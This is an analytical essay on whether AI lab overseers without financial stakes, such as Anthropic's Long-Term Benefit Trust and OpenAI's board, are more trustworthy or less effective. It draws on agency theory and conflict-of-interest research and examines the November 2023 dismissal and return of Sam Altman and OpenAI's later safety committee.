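# Are AI lab overseers without a financial stake more trustworthy or less effective?

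## What financial disinterest is, and why it could help or hurt

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems give power over their management to people who own no part of them. Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) both raise money from investors, and both profess a mission that might one day require them to turn down revenue. An overseer is a person or body with formal power to question, delay, block or replace a company's management, such as a director, trustee, committee member, regulator or auditor. A financial stake is anything that makes the overseer gain or lose money as the company does, and financial disinterest is the lack of one. Economists since Adam Smith have had reasons to think disinterest a weakness in an overseer, though it sounds like a virtue.

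Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the reasoning on the AI companies' side. It announced a body of trustees without equity, whose appointees, Anthropic has since reported, now make up most of the company's board. Stockholders normally elect directors, can remove them and can sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares, all of which pushes a board toward the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic worries about externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. The general public would bear much of the damage from a national security failure or a large economic disruption, but it can't bargain with an AI company over terms as a customer or supplier can. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. It judged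 this insufficient because the form lets directors weigh the public's interest without making them answerable to the public, so it added the trustees, in an arrangement it calls an experiment.

By contrast, when OpenAI (2019) created a for-profit arm under its original nonprofit, it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in that arm at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Since October 2025, OpenAI has put more emphasis on the advantages of a stake. Its *Our structure* describes a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that appoints every director of the for-profit company and oversees safety through a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The Foundation also owns 26% of the company, a holding worth about $130 billion when the deal closed, which OpenAI presents as "aligning long-term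 incentives around impact and growth".

### Kinds of stake

Equity is the most obvious stake, since shares and options gain value as the company does. Pay tied to profit gives the same incentive to someone who owns no shares. A ban on shareholding would leave other stakes in place. A trustee may hope for a later job at the company, or for board seats and consulting work that its executives could help her get. A director's main employer may sell the company computing power, or buy its models at a price that depends on goodwill. A flat fee is not strictly a stake, because it does not depend on how well the company does, but an overseer who needs the fee has a reason not to annoy whoever can end it.

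Financial disinterest is different from independence, which laws and stock exchanges define as freedom from ties to management. A director can meet that test while holding many shares, and a founder's old friend who owns nothing is disinterested but hardly independent. OpenAI lists ten "independent directors" of its Foundation alongside the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the label alone does not establish what any of them owns.

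An overseer can also have an institutional stake, which belongs to the body the overseer serves. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is an example. Its directors may not keep the money themselves, but they run a charity whose budget rises and falls with the company. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to further shares, which pays out if the share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years. Under the older structure, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the cap. An ordinary shareholding, by contrast, gains from the first dollar. Reid Hoffman's interest in 2019 was even less direct, because he sat on the nonprofit's board while his charitable foundation was among the investors.

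It is unclear how closely an institutional stake's influence on a director resembles that of her own money. It might influence her less, because she cannot spend it on herself. It might also be harder to resist, because she can truthfully tell herself that the money will do good.

### Why having no stake could help

One argument for financial disinterest comes from the study of nonprofits. According to Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that hospitals, nursing homes and colleges often organise as nonprofits because of contract failure, which occurs when buyers cannot judge or bargain over what they are buying. A patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency cannot shop around and may never learn whether the treatment was any good, so the hospital could skimp without her knowing. The non-distribution constraint reassures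 her. Under this rule, a nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Its managers have less reason to skimp because they cannot take home the savings.

The argument applies loosely to AI. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company tested a model properly before releasing it, so they have reason to prefer that whoever can stop the release does not profit from it. But Hansmann's patient is a customer, and many of the people Anthropic worries about are not. The non-distribution constraint also binds a whole organisation, whereas a company with disinterested trustees can still reward its investors and staff with equity, so the engineers who run the safety tests may own shares.

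*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes Hansmann's reasoning and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. The usual argument is that a nonprofit manager gains less by cheating than a for-profit manager does. The article objects that each manager considers only whether cheating beats not cheating. Poor work takes less effort as well as less money, so a manager who cannot keep the savings can still benefit by working less. Whether the conclusion holds for nonprofits is partly an empirical question, which studies of hospitals and nursing homes can address. For overseers, the objection seems right as far as it goes, because giving up shares does not remove the temptation to put in less effort.

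The psychological argument for disinterest is that a financial stake can bias people who don't mean to cheat. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, distinguish automatic mental processes, which are fast, effortless and closed to introspection, from controlled ones, which are slow and deliberate. They argue that self-interest tends to work automatically and professional duty by deliberation, so self-interest affects judgment first and biases the reasoning that ought to correct it. People ask "Can I believe it?" about things they want to believe, and "Must I believe it?" about things they don't. An overseer with shares could apply the first, more lenient standard to an ambiguous safety test and still feel honest.

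Distance from the victims makes this worse. An auditor about to write a damaging report knows which managers and employees it will hurt, while the investors it would protect are a large group of strangers. The public that an unsafe AI system might harm is even larger and harder to picture. Deliberate effort can override an automatic response, but people have a limited capacity for it. In one experiment that Moore and Loewenstein describe, people who had to remember a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad much more often than people who had to remember two digits. A part-time overseer with a thick file to read and a release date next week probably has little of that capacity to spare.

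Much of this is inference from neighbouring research. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the point more directly by comparing the public statements of people with conflicting interests with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party swayed both, even where participants had clear incentives to be objective. If participants had only been misrepresenting their views to help their side, their private judgements should have been unbiased. The researchers infer that participants believed their own biased assessments. This weakens the case for any remedy that relies on punishing dishonesty. Moore and Loewenstein also doubt that penalties can work, because most such lapses go undetected. A National Academies review of the same psychology in medicine likewise concerns well-intentioned people who succumb to bias.

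So there is a decent case for removing financial stakes. Moore and Loewenstein call eliminating conflicts "the first line of defense", but they also expect it to fall short. Affiliation swayed participants in the 2010 experiments, and the earlier paper cites role-playing studies in which people with no money at stake still favoured their own side when judging what was fair. A trustee with no financial stake still has an affiliation if they like the founders and have worked with them for years.

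### Why it could hurt

Adam Smith doubted in 1776 that the directors of a joint-stock company, who manage other people's money, would watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners watching over their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with that passage and builds a theory of agency on the problem. A principal engages an agent to act on the principal's behalf and gives her some power to decide, but the agent has her own interests. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour (bonding), and the loss that remains after both.

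Jensen and Meckling give the example of an owner who runs his firm and then sells part of it. While he owns everything, a dollar of company money spent on thicker carpets costs him a dollar. Once he owns 95%, it costs him 95 cents, so he spends a little more on such perks. They thought the bigger problem was probably that as his share falls, he has less reason to search for new ventures or learn about new technologies, because other people will collect more of the gains.

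This argument was originally about managers. Applied to an overseer, the argument is that reading technical reports, questioning engineers and arguing with a chief executive all take effort, and someone with no financial stake earns nothing from that effort. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) deals with monitoring directly. In law, accounting and medical partnerships, the professionals who do the work also own the firm and share liability for one another's mistakes, which gives them a stronger reason to check each other's work.

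In all these examples, though, owners are watching over their own money. A mission guardian is a person empowered to put a company's social purpose ahead of its investors' returns. She acts for a public that did not hire her, and owning shares would make her watchful on the shareholders' behalf. Jensen and Meckling also explicitly assume that outside owners care about ownership only for its effect on their wealth. That simplification is reasonable in a theory about managers spending company money on perks such as carpets, but it leaves out the main motive of a trustee who took the post because she fears what AI could do.

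Fama and Jensen separate managing decisions (proposing and carrying them out) from controlling them (approving and monitoring them). They argue that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial results survive by giving these jobs to different people. They do not conclude that every board needs owners on it. In their account, outside directors are motivated by their reputations. Most have senior jobs elsewhere, and a breakdown of control at a company they oversee lowers their value in the job market. Nonprofit boards rely on donors who serve without pay, and whose continuing gifts of money or time show other donors that they take the task seriously.

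Concern for their reputations may not motivate directors as strongly at an AI company. In Fama and Jensen's account, directors' reputations suffer when an outside takeover exposes their failure, and a company is hard to take over when most of its board answers to trustees. Directors may also earn further board seats through a reputation for getting along with chief executives.

Hwang and Lund propose a different substitute for monitoring by shareholders: a firm's purpose. Foundations or charitable trusts control the brewer Carlsberg and the watchmaker Rolex, and such firms can do well even though ordinary shareholders don't control them. Hwang and Lund's explanation is that an authentic and specific purpose gives managers direction and motivates employees, which partly replaces monitoring. Their essay, which opens with Anthropic's trust, offers one of the more encouraging theories for disinterested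 oversight. But an AI lab's purpose may require it to withhold its product, which a brewery's purpose seldom does.

Financial sacrifice may even make misconduct more likely. McCombs School of Business' *Why Do Nonprofits Misreport Their Financial Performance?* reports an experiment in which participants played nonprofit managers and could inflate the share of spending that went to their programmes. Among mission-driven participants, 33% of those on lower pay did so, compared with 14% of those on higher pay. Eric Chan attributes this to "moral license", meaning that people who feel they have already given something up find misconduct easier to justify. The experiment varied salary rather than equity, so it applies to trustees only by analogy, but it is a reason not to treat modest pay as proof of good character.

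### An illustration with numbers

A small invented example shows how both arguments can be right at once. The figures illustrate the logic and describe no real company.

Suppose an overseer owns a share *s* of a company that wants to release a new AI model. Blocking the release would cost the company *V*. The model is hazardous with probability *p*. She can find out only by investigating, and she would pay *c* to avoid that effort. If a hazardous model is released, the harm costs the company *D* in lawsuits, fines and lost business. She would give up *M* to prevent that harm, out of conscience or concern for her reputation. She may block a release only after finding a hazard; otherwise an overseer with no shares could block everything without effort or financial loss.

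If she knows that the model is hazardous, blocking it is worth *M* to her, plus *sD*, her share of the loss that the company avoids. It costs her *sV*. She blocks when

*M* + *sD* > *sV*.

Before she investigates, she expects to find a hazard only with probability *p*. Looking is therefore worth her while when

*p*(*M* + *sD* − *sV*) > *c*.

Take *p* = 2%, *c* = $0.1 million and *V* = $10 billion.

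| Case | *s* | *M* | *D* | Gain to her from blocking a known hazard | Value to her of investigating | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $2m | any | $2m | $0.04m | Does not look |
| B | 0.1% | $2m | 0 | −$8m | None | Releases even a known hazard |
| C | 0.1% | $2m | $100bn | $92m | $1.84m | Looks, and blocks a hazard |
| D | 0 | $20m | any | $20m | $0.4m | Looks, and blocks a hazard |

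In case B, the overseer's share of the forgone $10 billion is $10 million, five times what preventing the harm is worth to her, so she approves the release even though she knows the model is hazardous. Taking away her shares fixes this problem but not the one in case A. The overseer in case A would block a known hazard, but she never learns of one because she doesn't investigate. Investigating costs $0.1 million, which is more than a 2% chance of preventing a harm is worth to her when she values preventing it at $2 million. An overseer without shares investigates only if *M* exceeds *c*/*p*, which is $5 million here. A company can meet that condition by choosing overseers who care more, as in case D, or by making investigation cheaper with staff and direct access to test results. The overseer in case A would investigate if it cost her less than $0.04 million.

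Case C is the argument for a stake, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The condition for investigating rearranges to *M* + *s*(*D* − *V*) > *c*/*p*, so a shareholding adds to her motive only if the harm would cost the company more than blocking the release would. *D* excludes harm to outsiders that never leads to a lawsuit or a lost sale, and those are the externalities that led Anthropic to create its trust. Her share of *D* is also capped because shares cannot fall below zero, so a shareholder loses no more money on them from a catastrophe that ruins a country than from one that ruins only the company.

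An institution's stake belongs in the same sum to the extent that an overseer counts the institution's money as her own. A foundation with 26% of this company would forgo $2.6 billion by blocking the release. Self-serving bias affects the sum by lowering *p*, the overseer's estimate of the chance of a hazard. If the overseer in case C sincerely persuades herself that this chance is 0.1%, investigating is worth only $92,000 to her, and she stops looking.

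### Five questions to ask of an overseer

In the example, an overseer who looks for a hazard will recognise it, and a release she blocks stays blocked. Real overseers may miss hazards even when they look, and the releases they block may go ahead anyway, so comparing them requires knowing more than their financial interests.

Money or loyalty can bias how an overseer weighs evidence. Her expertise, including where she gets her information, is a separate matter. Fama and Jensen note that university trustees, who are mostly donors and not specialists in education or research, depend on reports from inside the university and on outside peer review. An AI company's trustees would be in much the same position if they had no technical staff of their own, probably with less peer review to rely on.

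Power means that a formal right works even when others resist its use. A LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, notes that such a trust exists to act against "massively incentivized stakeholders", and that its founding document could leave it powerless in practice even if none of its drafters intended this.

Accountability concerns who can demand reasons from the overseer, sue her, or remove her. Stockholders can do this to ordinary directors, but at nonprofits often almost nobody can. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* attributes the failure of nonprofit oversight partly to strict rules on who may sue.

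Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of the people she oversees. Money can cause it, and so can career hopes, reliance on them for information, friendship or a shared outlook. How overseers are chosen can affect the risk of capture as well as accountability. At Anthropic, the existing trustees choose new ones and, according to Anthropic, consult the company when they do.

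## OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who removed him owned no part of OpenAI. The fourth held shares worth about $4 billion, and he was the one who publicly recanted within three days. The episode is therefore not clear proof that directors without shares can't stand up to a company full of people who have them.

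### The rules and the directors

Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI's example was a decision about payouts to investors and employees. Staff and investors also signed agreements that the company's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

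OpenAI's board had eight members in 2019, three of them employees. By November 2023 it had six, including the same three employees. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) identifies the other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, as the independent directors, and none of them held equity. OpenAI described its board as majority independent, but only half of its members were independent.

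The largest known stake belonged to Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that his vested shares (those he had already earned the right to keep) were worth $4 billion when the board dismissed Altman, according to unsealed court evidence.

| Director | Position | Stake in OpenAI | Other ties that could conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
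| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No shares held directly | Controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested outsiders' money |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chairman | Eligible for equity as an employee | Belonged to the management he oversaw |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | About $4 billion | Belonged to the management he oversaw |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None | Quora's chat platform, Poe |
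| Tasha McCauley | Technology executive | None | Effective altruism |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | None | Effective altruism; links to Anthropic |

The 2019 rules allowed a minority of directors to have a financial interest in OpenAI, and Sutskever clearly had one, although Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that no director could. The voting rule did not keep him out of the decision to remove Altman, so the board seems not to have regarded the removal as a conflict between investors and the mission, though it became one within a day or two.

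Critics had other reasons to doubt the independent directors. Fan and Nguyen count D'Angelo's Poe as a competitor of OpenAI, although he has described it as closer to a collaborator. McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear a catastrophe from AI, and Fan and Nguyen treat the directors' ties to it as a possible source of bias. It seems odd to call a fear of dangerous AI a conflict of interest when the directors' job was to make AI safe. The links Fan and Nguyen describe between the movement's funders and Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, are harder to dismiss.

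Sutskever raised the same worry about Toner in a sworn deposition in October 2025, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Toner had published an article the month before the dismissal that, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her. He did not suggest that she stood to make money. If she favoured Anthropic, it was because she knew people there and shared their outlook, which a ban on shareholding would not prevent.

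### The five days

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He told the lawyers that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a series of departures. After he talked with the independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo, taking most of the screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

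On Friday the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered it in doing its job. The directors gave no example of what he had hidden or misstated and did not publish the memo. They had met without Brockman, whom they removed as chairman but asked to stay on as president. He resigned the same day. Murati became interim chief executive. By Brockman's account, she was the only member of the management team who had known in advance. Microsoft, which had put roughly $13 billion into OpenAI, learned of Altman's removal about a minute before the public did, and an investor told Fortune that investors had received no warning.

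By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and newspapers reported that the board wanted him back. According to Sutskever, the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over leadership of OpenAI. He was very unhappy with the idea, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

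The executives also met the board after the dismissal. They told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. As Sutskever recalls it, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them. Her answer was defensible on paper, since everyone who held equity had signed an agreement putting the charter ahead of their equity, but it had no chance of calming several hundred people who had just learned that their shares might be worthless.

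On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab at Microsoft. By Fan and Nguyen's count, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. (Other accounts put the workforce at about 770.) The employees told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all of them.

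Sutskever changed sides that day. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He also threatened to quit unless the board he sat on resigned.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. Its members would be Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Brockman returned as president. Neither he nor Altman got a board seat at first, but Altman regained his in March 2024. Microsoft's role in choosing the new directors is disputed. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* describes an opposing lawyer pressing Altman about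 his conditions for returning, which included vetting the new board with Nadella's approval. Altman says the old board invited him back and he accepted because he cared about the mission and the people.

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI employees were waiting to sell shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the *Harvard Law Review* published in 2025, describes a sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier price could expect about $2.8 million. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of purchases from employees and considered marking OpenAI's equity down to zero. The sale closed in February 2024, after Altman had returned.

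### The review and the trial

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the directors rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond.

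Taylor and Summers, who hired the firm, got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back, which is some reason to be cautious about the findings. But Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

Much more came out under oath in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that a director who had voted for the removal spoke of a "toxic culture of lying".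 Murati complained that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman denied it. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal.

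The verdict does not help to decide between them. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors were unanimous and that the judge said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026) notes that the jury never reached the merits, which in any case concerned Musk's donations and not Altman's dismissal. Musk has vowed to appeal.

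The testimony itself is stronger evidence, because several people who worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts of him, and two of them had helped to bring him back. Murati and Sutskever have since founded AI companies, so neither is a neutral witness. But Sutskever had little to gain financially by discrediting the man who runs OpenAI, since he told the court that his stake in the company was now worth roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

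If the former directors' account is right, they had trouble overseeing the chief executive well before November. A part-time board learns most of what it knows about a company from its chief executive. Directors who come to believe he is misleading them cannot easily check, because the people who could verify what he says work for him.

### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers the most developed theory of why the board lost. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. If a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting more, each small shareholder knows that her own choice will not decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for the pollution and accepts the offer. Directors who want to keep control anticipate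 this and increase pollution themselves before a bidder can. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders.

OpenAI and Anthropic both did so, but the Harvard chapter argues that they were guarding against the wrong people, since neither had many small shareholders to fear. They depended instead on a few hundred researchers whom they could hardly replace and a few suppliers of computing power, and had paid both groups partly in equity because a startup has little else to offer. The chapter calls these people superstakeholders. Like shareholders, they want profit, but a shareholder who sells leaves the company as it was, whereas researchers who leave or a supplier who cuts off the servers can destroy it. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off the servers.

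Equity also makes employees more willing to see their employer take risks. Someone paid only a salary tends to prefer a cautious employer, because she could lose her job if a gamble fails and earns nothing extra if it succeeds. If she owns shares, she gains from a success too. OpenAI's employees didn't even have to fear unemployment, because other companies were eager to hire AI developers and Microsoft had promised to take all of them.

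This is convincing as an account of power. The directors kept their legal authority throughout the five days, and no court or shareholder vote overturned their decision. They gave way because the employees could leave together and had somewhere to go. The employees had signed promises to put the charter first, but this made no difference because the promises did not oblige them to stay.

The chapter's claims about motive are less well supported, and it describes its account of what happened as speculation. The pending share sale gave employees a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but they may also have liked him, feared losing years of work, or believed what they wrote about the board's competence. One could try to separate these motives by checking whether employees with few shares were slower to sign, but about 96% of the staff signed, which leaves hardly anyone to compare them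 with.

Removing the directors' financial stakes also did less than it may seem. OpenAI's employees would have held shares whatever its directors owned, as employees at ordinary startups do. But a startup's directors are usually investors who want roughly what the staff want, so they seldom provoke a fight of this kind. Without stakes, OpenAI's directors could act against the financial interests of everyone else in the company, as the designers intended, but nobody had arranged for them to win the resulting fight.

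The chapter considers two ways to reduce the pressure. A company could tie employees' share awards to safety, so that they received fewer shares after an accident. But such awards typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Whoever measured safety would also control everybody's pay, and a board that had already drifted could not be trusted with that power, so the chapter suggests an outside referee like Anthropic's trust. Alternatively, a company could pay its staff in cash and borrow from lenders who would forgive the debt if it kept to its mission, but few lenders would offer such terms on the scale an AI company needs.

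### Would directors with shares have done better?

Sutskever had billions of dollars at stake and worked at OpenAI every day. If the board misjudged the staff because it lacked a stake and was distant from them, he should have seen the revolt coming. But he said in the deposition transcript that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". His case is the closest thing to a test, and it counts against the Harvard chapter's suggestion that the nonprofit board misread the staff because it was too far removed from them, though one person's misjudgement can't refute it.

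Sutskever was also the director who backed down most publicly. Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that he had not worried about losing his equity and had supported Altman's return to save the company from destruction. That may be true, but Moore and Loewenstein's work on self-interest suggests that he might not have known if the money had influenced him. Having helped found the company and faced its angry staff in person may also have swayed him. Whatever his reasons, having a stake did not make him steadier than the directors who had none.

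Suppose D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had each owned 0.1% of OpenAI, worth $80 million at the $80 billion valuation. They would have had a strong reason to find out how Microsoft and the staff would react before acting, and an even stronger reason not to act, because investors were soon considering whether the company was worth anything without Altman. Shares would have strengthened the case for removing him only if keeping him seemed likely to reduce the company's value more than losing him would, and hardly any investor thought that. Directors with equity might well have kept their seats, but mainly because they would not have tried to remove Altman.

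Investors with board seats have one advantage over directors who merely own some shares. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms that fund a startup usually get seats on its board and a say in hiring and firing its managers. When such investors remove a founder, they can promise the staff that funding will continue. OpenAI's independent directors could not promise this, because the investors had not been consulted and wanted Altman back. The directors lacked a wealthy ally, and owning shares themselves would not have given them one.

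The other explanations have more direct evidence. Sutskever said that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". The memo supports his account. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, as did several of its stories about other people. She had heard one of these, about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Another concerned what Altman had told her about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, on a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever did not speak to Lightcap or Kwon. "It didn't occur to me," he said of speaking to the people named in the memo, and he did not recall any director proposing to interview them.

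Murati, Lightcap and Kwon were the first three names on the employees' letter. The board had built its case on Murati's testimony and made her interim chief executive, then lost her support within three days. Two other people whose experiences the memo described also signed the letter. If the directors had talked to those two before firing Altman, they would have either gained witnesses or learned that they had none.

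The accusations may still have been true. Sutskever said that he had since learned nothing that changed his view of the facts, only "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and Murati repeated the substance of her complaint under oath in 2026. But in November 2023 the directors would not or could not show anyone else the evidence that had persuaded them, so employees had to choose between believing an unexplained accusation and supporting a chief executive who had made many of them rich.

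The directors communicated poorly partly because they chose to keep their plan secret. They feared that Altman would stop them, and with half the board made up of executives, he might have. Secrecy also left them no time to win over Microsoft, prepare a successor who would stay, or test the evidence. A more experienced board might instead have suspended Altman during an open investigation by outside lawyers. Staff could then have waited for the outcome, though Altman would also have had time to organise.

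I don't think the board lacked allies only because its directors had no financial stake. Inexperience and secrecy caused much of the problem, and a board without shares could correct both. But even a well-prepared board would have to contend with the ability of employees and Microsoft to leave. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that two Harvard legal scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, go further and think the directors damaged the cause they meant to protect.

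Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a committee might well have gathered better evidence than Sutskever's memo, but it would still have needed a way to deal with 670 people who had a standing job offer from Microsoft.

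## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2025

Within a year of Altman's return, OpenAI had a safety committee much like the one Fan and Nguyen recommend. In September 2024 it turned its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which until then had made recommendations, into an independent oversight committee of the board, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The committee can hold back a model, which is less drastic than removing the chief executive, as the directors did in 2023.

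### The attorneys general's conditions

State officials have a say in OpenAI's structure because it began as a charity. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed it to reconsider. In October 2025, they agreed not to oppose a revised plan in return for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

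Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and it can also remove them. These rights come from a special class of shares rather than its 26% stake, so it keeps them even if the stake shrinks. Other investors cannot appoint directors, but according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders cannot use this vote to remove members of the Foundation's own board, to which the committee belongs.

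Both attorneys general required OpenAI Group's directors to decide safety and security questions by the mission alone, without weighing investors' returns as directors of a public benefit corporation normally would. The 2019 rules kept directors with stakes out of certain votes, whereas the 2025 rule lets all directors vote but restricts the reasons they may act on. Moore and Loewenstein's work suggests that the 2025 restriction is a weak safeguard by itself, because people who sincerely try to ignore an interest can still reason in its favour.

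The rule also leaves room for argument about what the mission requires. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, benefits all of humanity. A director could honestly count a new model's benefits as a reason to release it. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes a structure in which "the company's mission and commercial success advance together", and a director who believes that can still consider revenue as a means to the mission.

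The committee oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment. It can require precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. But neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need its approval.

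Kolter is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get about safety. This access would have helped the directors of 2023, who depended on Altman for information, but it gives Kolter only what management chooses to tell the board. The Foundation has a broader right to use the company's research, models and employees free of charge. If the Foundation and the company disagree about how much help is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

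The attorneys general also wanted the Foundation to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board within a year. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission from the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. Many charities never face this much questioning, although the SSC's members do not have to attend these meetings.

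Neither list of conditions bars directors from owning OpenAI shares. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides whether directors' outside interests compromise their independence.

### The Foundation's stake

Even if no member of the committee owns a stake in OpenAI, they all serve a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, and that stock has risen in price. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By March the total had reached $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, calculated in September that if all this money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake has shrunk from 26% to 22.3% of OpenAI but grown in value from $130 billion to about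 $190 billion.

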